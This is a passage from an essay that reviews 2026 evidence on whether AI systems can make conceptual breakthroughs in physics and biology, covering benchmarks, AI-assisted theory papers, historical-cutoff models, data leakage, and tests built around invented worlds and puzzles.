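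When several theories fit the same data, as Lorentz's and Einstein's did, a program needs some other way to choose. One candidate is the minimum description length principle, which favours the theory with the smallest total:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data that the theory leaves unexplained

A preference for simplicity would favor the shorter of Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, if physicists could agree on how to write both down. But simple theories are often wrong. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson's atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, which was simple and matched what physicists knew at the time. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits the data, recovered all 100 physics formulas in one test. Its makers had given it clean data with the variables already chosen, the same advantage that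 BACON had.

Using AI to check AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries about automated laboratories in which related models propose the hypothesis, design the experiment and validate the result, because the models may share blind spots. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of the errors each check misses are the same for all three, about 5 per cent get through, fifty times as many. Jeannot adds that developers may then train the next models on the flawed results.

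### Research calculations in physics

*Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), the Russian version of a New York Times article from late November, reports that physicists see their field differently from mathematics because neither people nor AI models can make a major advance in physics by thought alone. Theorists usually have several contradictory ideas that fit the known experiments, and they need telescopes or particle colliders to choose between them. Marcela Carena, who runs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, said that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Some physicists are still anxious about AI. The astrophysicist Janna Levin is hurrying to finish a project so that there will be a record that a person did it before AI could.

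Concrete calculation is the part of physics most like mathematics, and AI systems are now extremely good at it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) is a collection of 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, which is roughly when the information inside starts to come out. A published paper contains a similar calculation for five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them by computer without going wrong at the points where the equations break down. This took Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, about a day.

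OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 in a single run, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Without web access it still solved 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra's first score was nearly 90 per cent. When Raju's team showed it the official solutions, it attributed the discrepancies to errors in them, and the specialists confirmed that it was right. About one in ten of the specialists' own answers had been wrong. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day to look for errors.

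Chandra and colleagues caution that leakage is possible because some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems. The team describes the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. The one problem that Astra missed instead gave a curve and asked for an equation of a certain type that would produce it. No model found the intended answer. The team kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data, even bending some rules to do so. This is close to abduction, but the answer also depended on a play on words, so we can conclude little from this one failure.

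A physicist has to build a theory and ask a good question about it before there is anything to calculate. In the team's experience, agents are weak at choosing the question. Agents that had to invent new problems concentrated on details that people find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, they rarely switched to an easier one that was just as interesting. The team says agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems, but acknowledges that it hasn't measured this.

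*FrontierPhysics* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an agent has to read the literature, plan the work, do it and write a paper. Programs check the results, and specialists' marking criteria cover the quality of the research. The developers tested 22 models in 26 configurations, and the best configuration passed 46 of its 168 runs, or 27 per cent. From reading the agents' work, they found that the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or errors in carrying out the plan. The test is harsh, since a run fails if it misses a single essential requirement, but the results suggest that these systems find a whole piece of research much harder than the calculation at the end of it.

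### Two proposals from November 2026

In November physicists working with Astra published two more ambitious proposals. One concerned the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points to make a theory easier to define and calculate with, but they have struggled for decades to do this with the Standard Model. The theory treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and a grid tends to add unwanted partner particles that remove the difference.

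Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, announced a step towards a solution on 15 November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". One open question is whether the grid version becomes the right theory as the spacing shrinks to zero. OpenAI published Craig's account on its own site and had an incentive to present the work favourably, so his caution deserves some weight.

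The other proposal attracted far more attention. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted an 83-page paper that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran had worked with Astra through about 400 million tokens. The paper recovers a version of Einstein's equations at low energies, and also the Bekenstein–Hawking formula for the entropy of a black hole:

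S = A / 4

where A is the area of the black hole's surface in the natural units of quantum gravity.

This agreement is a weaker test than it may seem, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. A black hole as heavy as the Sun should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, over 40 million times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so its glow is far too faint to detect. String theory and loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival approaches, also recover the formula in at least some cases. Producing the formula therefore doesn't set a theory apart from its rivals, although failing to produce it would be a serious problem.

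Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, thinks that the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. The paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts from general relativity and replaces its ordinary quantities with quantum operators. Unlike ordinary numbers, operators can give different results when multiplied in a different order, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. The resulting theory is also not guaranteed to reproduce general relativity. The original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim says that the paper solves none of the big problems from that time, but sidesteps a few and assumes away or leaves out the rest.

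Oppenheim has developed a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and expects AI to reach quantum gravity before long. His objections also required no new experiment. Specialists can often reject a bad theory at their desks within a day, though confirming a good one may take decades.

### A simulated laboratory and a confirmed hypothesis

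Biologists can usually test an idea, though it may take years. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (March 2025) avoided the wait by using a computer-simulated laboratory. ChatGPT played a scientist investigating a Nobel-worthy problem in molecular genetics, from the first hypothesis to the interpretation of results. It made only incremental discoveries, produced no truly original hypothesis and failed to spot anomalies in its results, yet it was confident that it had succeeded completely. The researchers concluded that such systems do well only when they can draw on an existing account of the field or on what human scientists know.

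The missed anomalies are the most important finding for the leap argument, because new ideas often begin when someone notices something odd. But the experiment tested a version of ChatGPT from early 2025 at the latest, more than a year before reasoning models began to settle famous conjectures, and few human scientists would solve a Nobel-worthy problem either.

Later systems have done better. Jedlička's August 2026 survey, *Quo Vadis?*, describes a hypothesis from Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose ideas and criticise one another's. The hypothesis concerned pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and help spread antibiotic resistance. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical pieces had got into very different species. The pieces travel in virus-like particles, each with a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium.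 The DNA pieces make their own heads but have to take tails from viruses. Penadés's group found that they can use tails from several different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a change of tail lets the DNA move into a new species.

The human research group had spent roughly a decade on the problem and had done its experiments, but not yet published them, before it put the question to Co-Scientist. After about two days, Co-Scientist ranked the group's explanation first. Jedlička's account, in which the human project confirmed the hypothesis later, reverses this order.

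However, the question contained much of the answer. Penadés's group named the DNA pieces, summarised what biologists knew about them, and asked how they spread between species, so people had already chosen the surprising fact that needed explaining. The group had also published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces steal tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist could use it. The remaining step was to think of tails from *different* viruses. Penadés has said that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system put them together. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to the system but not in history. It is a good example of abduction from published facts, but not of a leap to something that existing knowledge made improbable.

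Another system in Jedlička's survey, FutureHouse's Robin, worked on a problem that people had not already solved. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, and proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. The drug gave encouraging results in laboratory tests outside the body. Robin's makers estimate that it analysed hundreds of papers in 30 minutes, work that would have taken people 294 hours. Ripasudil may turn out to be a valuable new result, but it does not change the concepts of eye medicine.

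### Whether anyone would notice a breakthrough

None of the AI achievements that Jedlička collects from physics and biology changed a field's concepts. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Defenders of AI can reply that scientists often ignore conceptual breakthroughs at first. Around 1950 Barbara McClintock reported that some genetic elements in maize move from place to place. Many geneticists took little notice until others found such elements in bacteria in the late 1960s, and she received a Nobel Prize only in 1983. Penadés's research on moving DNA belongs to the subject she started.

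Suppose a field takes ten years on average to recognise a conceptual breakthrough, and that recognition is equally likely at any time. The chance of recognition within the first year is then 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10 per cent. If AI systems had made five such breakthroughs a year ago, there would still be a 61 per cent chance that nobody had recognised any of them. The lack of a recognised breakthrough by late 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that AI can't make one.

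But the delay gives no reason to believe that unrecognised breakthroughs exist, since scientists ignore most unusual ideas because the ideas are wrong. McClintock also had years of careful experiments behind her claim. An AI system that produces a thousand bold hypotheses without any experiments gives biologists much less reason to reconsider them.

### Effects on the scientific literature

If language models were changing science more gradually, the change might show up in what scientists write. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They looked for changes in trend after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and found few. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent and 199 significantly less frequent.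 The word "delve" rose sharply until 2024 and then fell.

To see whether topics were narrowing, the researchers measured how much the vocabularies of two papers differ, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none, and averaged this over many pairs. The average barely changed in mathematics and physics. It fell steadily in computer science, but that fall began long before 2022. It also fell in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but most of this apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

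This is good evidence that language models had not transformed ordinary scientific writing by 2025, but we can't learn much from it about breakthroughs, because one paper like Watson and Crick's would barely change an average over millions. The data also end before the models of 2026. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that submissions in high-energy theory to the main preprint server have since risen by about 30 per cent in a year, after rising by no more than 8 per cent in any of the previous twenty years.

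Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than research without it. AI may be drawing researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, where existing theories are strongest. Or researchers in those subjects may have been the first to find AI useful.

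### Why physics and biology lag behind mathematics

Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics six to twelve months behind mathematics. This assumes that physics will follow the same path and only needs more time. The most obvious reason for the lag is slow verification. In physics, models do best on problems where somebody already knows the answer, as in Raju's 50 problems. Slow verification also holds back training, because developers can't reward a model for a correct theory of gravity when nobody knows which theory is correct.

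But slow experiments are only part of the explanation. The *FrontierPhysics* tasks had checks that could be applied immediately, and the best system still failed nearly three quarters of its runs. Oppenheim rejected the quantum gravity paper without waiting for any measurement. Current systems therefore seem to lack some of the judgement that good research needs. This fits the survey of 6,749 scientists, in which language models were poor judges of new ideas.

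That weakness in judgement may not last. In the spring of 2026 a leading model got Raju's first trial problem wrong. In September the best models solved about 60 per cent of his collection, and in October Astra solved 98 per cent. Judgement might improve as quickly, although developers would need some way to reward it. Research that depends on cell cultures, clinical trials or telescopes will not speed up at the same rate.

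Mathematics is also further ahead of physics and biology in results than in new concepts. Lean can check a proof almost at once, but number theorists found no new concept in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Faster experiments would let AI systems settle more questions in physics and biology, but they wouldn't by themselves lead anyone to ask, as John Snow did, whether cholera spreads through water.

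## Experiments that test for the leap directly

A few researchers have tried to test directly whether an AI system could reach an idea like Einstein's or ask a question like Snow's. Some train a model only on old texts and look for later discoveries in its answers. Others invent worlds with unfamiliar laws, set puzzles in which the natural answer is wrong, or secretly alter a system's rules and ask the model what changed.

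### Training a model on the past

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He sees this as a test of general AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting in *Nature*.

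The cutoff date is an odd choice for testing the leap. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though he got half the correct angle. A model that had read this work would still have a lot to do, since Einstein needed four more years to reach the right equations. But it would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks language models cannot come up with, so if it succeeded, he could fairly reply that Einstein had made the leap for it. To test Zahavy's claim, the training texts would have to stop before 1907.

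Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cutoff date. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. He helped it a good deal by describing physical effects that people could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment, a version of Einstein's accelerating box.

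The model occasionally produced an interesting answer. It once wrote that in the photoelectric effect light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of the time it failed, writing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Even the good answer is hard to judge. Physics books from before 1900 discuss at length Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model may have repeated an old idea that happened to fit the evidence in the prompt. Since the lift scenario contains the equivalence principle, a success on general relativity would have shown only that the model could work from Einstein's starting point.

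Hla's failures are also weak evidence that language models can't make leaps, because his model may have been too small to do physics. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which he posted under the name mhla, describes a version with 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A model of that size would probably fail an ordinary physics exam from 1899, so its failure to make a leap doesn't show that a more capable model couldn't.

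*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That is still only about a fiftieth of what the latest models of early 2024 were trained on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a set of Polish models, lists two other larger ones: Ranke-4B, trained on 80 billion tokens, and TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The best historical model they currently foresee would therefore be roughly four years behind the systems that settle famous conjectures.

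Old text is also worse training material. Publishers in 1930 produced no digital files, so all the text has to be scanned, and software that reads scans makes mistakes. In controlled experiments, models gained only 30 per cent as much from raw scanned text as from human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. To measure the effect of the old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages. The historical model did worse on average than the twin, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

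They also tested whether the 1930 model could learn something that did not exist in its time, by showing it a few Python programs and asking it to write others. It got 100 tries at each problem. All its correct answers were either one line long or small changes to an example. Its best was a function that undoes a simple cipher. The example program moved each letter five places forward, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus to move it back. The model did handle something absent from its training, but the example contained all but one character of the answer.

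### Leakage

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove such texts, but an earlier version of their 1930 model still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and named three of his laws. The larger version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Science and Technology Daily reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

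A small amount of later text might be enough to spoil a test. If one in a million of the model's training tokens came from after 1930, it would have trained on 260,000 later tokens, about as much as two books. Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. Levine's team used Anthropic's Claude models to judge the historical model's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this stage, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists, which few writers did in the 1920s.

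*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers calculate how improbable a description of each event is under the model, and they also ask the model about each event. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak. Wrong answers are evidence against a leak only if the model does well on earlier events, since a model that knows little history will get everything wrong. But a test of dated events may miss a leaked idea, such as curved space mentioned in a single modern footnote.

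A model's training cutoff can be blurry. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840, and measured how improbable each year's events were under the model. The events became gradually more surprising, starting some time before 1840. The court chronicles that make up most of the model's recent material stop in 1820, because officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. Surprise also rose for a different model whose training data contained the history used in the test, so rising surprise does not prove that a model is free of later text. Delays between events and the texts that record them also matter for rediscovery tests, because a model whose texts stop in 1906 may have learned mostly the physics of the 1890s.

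It would be much easier to make a strong modern model forget. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question.

Disguising the problem does not always work either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set dark energy against the theory that grey dust makes distant supernovae look dim, and another set relativity against Lorentz's ether. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one, it got 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Most of its apparent judgement was therefore memory.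 The exception was relativity, which it still got right every time, because the expression

1 / √(1 − v²)

is recognisable whatever anyone calls the variable. Relativity is the breakthrough that people most want to test, and it may be the hardest one to hide.

### Good predictions without the right law

Researchers can avoid leakage by training a model on simulated data and testing what it has learned. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it predicted the orbits well. They then adapted the model to estimate the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its estimates. Science and Technology Daily reports that the formulas were wrong and differed between solar systems, so the model had not found the law of gravity.

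It is easier to predict an orbit without understanding gravity than one might think. Suppose that a planet moves round the Sun in a circle, and that an observer measures its position from the Sun at regular intervals. If θ is the angle it covers between two observations, then

next position = 2 cos θ × (current position) − (previous position)

This rule is exact, so a program can work out θ from three observations and then predict the planet's position forever without using mass, force or distance. Each planet needs its own θ. Newton's law explains how θ depends on the planet's distance from the Sun, and it also covers comets and falling stones. But a system whose only goal is to predict the next position has little reason to look for that law.

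The orbit study is good evidence against the idea that a system that learns to predict well enough will also learn the underlying theory. This supports Zahavy's point that reducing errors would not have led anyone from Newton to Einstein. The study is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the orbit model was not trained on text or trained to propose and test laws. BACON did find Kepler's third law, but its programmers had built it to look for formulas. Mullainathan thinks that AI systems will need to combine human knowledge, real data and a grasp of mathematics, and that developers should score them on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accuracy.

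### Invented worlds

Dong Zhang gave frontier language models the task that the orbit model never had. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), a model reads 10 or 12 observations from a world with unfamiliar physics and has to work out its rules. The observations are in everyday language, and the model may not use words such as "force", "energy" or "Newton". The test has four stages:

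1. Propose a small set of rules that explains every observation.
2. Rewrite the rules so precisely that somebody else could apply them.
3. Use them to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review the earlier stages and report any mistakes.

Each stage takes place in a fresh session, and only the model's final text passes from one to the next. A trial succeeds only if the model passes the first three stages. In two of the worlds, the rules must also form an orderly system without repetition. Zhang fixed the marking criteria before running anything. Two AI judges applied them, and a person settled their disagreements when these exceeded a set rate.

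In the easiest world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the instant somebody pulls it and stops the instant the pull ends. In the next, which follows Aristotle, heavy things fall faster and smoke rises to its natural place. In the hardest, called Decay World, every quantity that an observer can measure shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a drink, the rate of a spinning top and the size of an orbit.

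Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world. Together they succeeded in 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none in Decay World.

These scores are harsh because one fault at any stage fails the whole trial. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right physics all five times but failed three trials because its rules were untidy. If we ignore tidiness, the three models succeeded in 9 of 15 trials. In Decay World, each trial included four numerical predictions, and the models got 37 of the 60 right (62 per cent). At that rate, a model would get all four right in only about 15 per cent of trials, so even a model with perfect rules would have failed most of them.

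None of the 60 predictions had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong amount, mostly because the model described the new world correctly in words and then went back to ordinary physics for the calculation. It typically assumed that energy was what decayed and calculated everything else from that. In the new world, a weight that swings 10 centimetres from the centre should swing only 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. But a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1 per cent a second, the weight would still swing about 6 centimetres.

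Gemini made a similar mistake earlier in the process. In four of its five trials in the first world, it proposed rules that included Newton's law even after reading observations that contradicted it. This is something like what the leap argument predicts. But GPT-5.5 reasoned as an Aristotelian in four trials out of five, although it must have read many times that Aristotle was wrong. The tendency to return to familiar physics therefore seems to vary among the three models, which makes it look less like a fixed limit.

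The models were poor at finding their own errors. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in one of the first three stages, and the model's review reported no mistakes in 22 of them. A system like this would need an outside check to discover that its new theory was wrong.

Zhang tested models from the first half of 2026 and had no human participants, so nobody knows how well physics students would do under the same conditions. The problem was also much tidier than real science. Every observation was true and relevant, so the models did not have to work out which ones mattered, and Zhang told them that some set of rules would explain all the observations.

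### Giving up the natural answer

Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato isolated one part of the problem that Gemini had with Newton, which is giving up an answer that comes naturally. The puzzles in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* ask a model to fill in the missing middle of a small system. In ordinary words, the smallest one goes like this:

1. An input arrives at one of several hidden positions. Every hidden position leads to the same output.
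2. A shuffle can rearrange the hidden positions. It never moves the one where the input arrives, and doing it twice puts everything back.
3. The natural way to complete this system is to have a single hidden position, so that the shuffle does nothing.
4. The puzzle then adds two requirements. The shuffle has to move something, and there can be at most three hidden positions.
5. Since the arrival position stays put, the shuffle must swap two others. The only answer is three positions, one fixed and two that change places.

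With up to four positions, there are 25 ways to fill in the tables, and three of them are this answer with the positions relabelled, so a random guess is right 12 per cent of the time. The researchers made harder puzzles by stringing hidden layers together and replacing swaps with longer cycles, until a random guess would succeed only about six times in ten billion.

The researchers tested 14 models on 259 puzzles. Across 13,300 answers to puzzles with the extra requirements, the models gave the natural but forbidden answer once. This doesn't show that they solved the puzzles, because a model can also avoid the natural answer by giving a different wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the one forbidden answer, broke a rule in 553 of its 560 answers to puzzles of the same type.

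The better evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the extra requirements, they gave the natural answer 106 times out of 108, so it was their default. With the requirements, they gave the correct answer 159 times out of 162. When the researchers changed the requirements so that the natural answer was correct, the models gave it all 54 times, so they were responding to the requirements and had not just learned to avoid obvious answers.

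Step-by-step reasoning seems to help with this. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answer directly. Llama solved 3 per cent of the larger chain puzzles and Qwen solved none. The much smaller gpt-oss 20B, which reasons first, solved 93 per cent. These models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Several reasoning models also scored badly, but mostly because they reached the limit on answer length. Raising that limit by half for four models increased their correct answers from 177 to 353 out of 432.

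Shi and his colleagues interpret Zahavy's claim as a prediction that models will keep returning to their default even when the requirements rule it out. If that is what he means, they have refuted it for several models. But Zahavy could reject this interpretation, because his claim is about where new axioms come from, and the researchers supplied both the requirements and the form of the answer. A comparable test for Einstein would have told him that gravity and acceleration are locally the same and that spacetime may curve, and then asked for the equations. A simple program that tries every possibility solved the smaller puzzles in at most about two seconds, so searching for the answer was not the hard part.

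The researchers acknowledge this and describe two further steps they have not yet tested. If the puzzle allows four hidden positions instead of three, there are two possible structures, because the shuffle can leave an extra position unchanged. Both fit everything the model knows, and only a later observation can show which is right. If the model has chosen the wrong one, there may then be no way to continue that fits the new evidence. It would have to go back and change its earlier answer, as astronomers had to give up Vulcan.

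### From symptom to cause

In the puzzles, a model learns exactly what is wrong with its first answer, whereas a scientist usually has only a symptom. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) introduced Elenchos, a test of whether a model can get from a symptom to its cause. The model gets a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (where every calculation consists of substituting one expression into another), and a copy in which the researchers may have secretly changed some rules. It has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

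An arithmetic example shows why the second question is harder. Suppose an altered calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of 14. Something has clearly changed, but the calculator may be adding before it multiplies or working from left to right, and both would give 20. Trying 4 × 3 + 2 distinguishes them, because adding first gives 20 and working from left to right gives 14. The solver has to think of both explanations and then choose a calculation for which they give different answers.

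Both frontier and weaker models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to work out how. They did much worse when several changes interacted, frequently finding only some of them. Longer reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

Elenchos comes closer than the other tests to abduction in Peirce's sense, because the model has to produce the hypothesis itself. It is also good evidence of a weakness, since a model can't copy the answer from a textbook. But every hidden cause is a change to a rule that the model can already see, so the task resembles finding a faulty part in a machine. Inferring Neptune was a similar task, but explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity.

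### What the tests leave out

Each of these tests leaves a different part of the work to the machine.

| Test | What people supplied | What the system had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hla's pre-1900 model | The phenomena, and for general relativity the lift thought experiment | The theory |
| Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues | Orbits that all obey one law | The law, though its training asked only for the next position |
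| Zhang | A dozen relevant observations and a promise that rules exist | The rules, and calculations that follow them |
| *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* | The requirements and the form of the answer | A structure different from its default |
| Steiglechner and colleagues | The original system and the altered one | The hidden change |

In every case, somebody had already decided that there was something to explain. No test has measured whether a system can pick out the one oddity worth pursuing among thousands, as Bell Burnell did. No test has asked a system to propose the requirements a better theory should meet, or to invent a kind of answer the question did not provide for. Nor has anyone measured whether a system would keep working on a good idea while the evidence seemed to be against it.

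These omissions partly favour Zahavy, because they include the part of the process that he thinks is impossible. But they also mean that nobody has seen a system fail at that part under fair conditions. Hla's model, which was tiny, is the only system in the table that had to produce a historical breakthrough.

### What a decisive test would need

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for a better experiment. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. The system would get all the knowledge available before that breakthrough and nothing from after it, and could use this collection both for training and during the test. The developers would not know the choice, which is a clear advantage over Hassabis's version. Developers who know that the target is general relativity can hardly avoid choosing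 training texts and prompts that lead towards it, even if they intend to be fair.

Experimenters should test a model on several breakthroughs. A capable system with a 20 per cent chance of finding any given breakthrough would fail a single test 80 per cent of the time, but it would fail all of ten tests only 11 per cent of the time. More tests also make leakage less of a worry. If each breakthrough has a 5 per cent chance of leaking into the training data, a single success could easily be due to a leak, but the chance of three or more leaks in ten is about 1 per cent. That assumes that the leaks are independent, and one misdated textbook could give away several breakthroughs at once. Experimenters should therefore also ask the model about related facts that no one could have worked out. For example, if a model can report that Eddington photographed an eclipse from the island of Príncipe in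 1919, its training data included text about relativity.

The committee should include cases in which the conventional explanation was right. For example, it could pair the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which required a new theory of gravity, with the one in Uranus's orbit, which was caused by an undiscovered planet. A system that always proposes a new theory would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong. The controls in Shi's study serve the same purpose on a small scale.

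The system also has to choose among its own ideas. The rules could let it write 10,000 theories of gravity but submit only ten. If one of the 10,000 is right, ten picked at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. A success would therefore show that the system could recognise a good idea as well as produce one.

It would also help to give hints in stages and record when the system succeeds, so that experimenters could measure how much help it needs instead of arguing over whether machines can leap. At first the system would get only the collection of texts. If it failed, the experimenters would point out the anomaly, then state the requirements for a new theory, and finally describe the thought experiment. A system that needs the last hint can deduce but may not be able to leap, whereas one that succeeds with no hints has done everything that Einstein did on paper.

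The remaining difficulty is that too little text exists from earlier periods to train a strong model. Developers could instead store today's strongest models unchanged. In ten or fifteen years, when scientists have recognised some of the conceptual breakthroughs made after those models finished training, experimenters could test whether the models reach them from what was known in 2026. The models would be full-sized, and their training data could not contain the later breakthroughs. But the results would take years to arrive and would describe systems that nobody uses any more.
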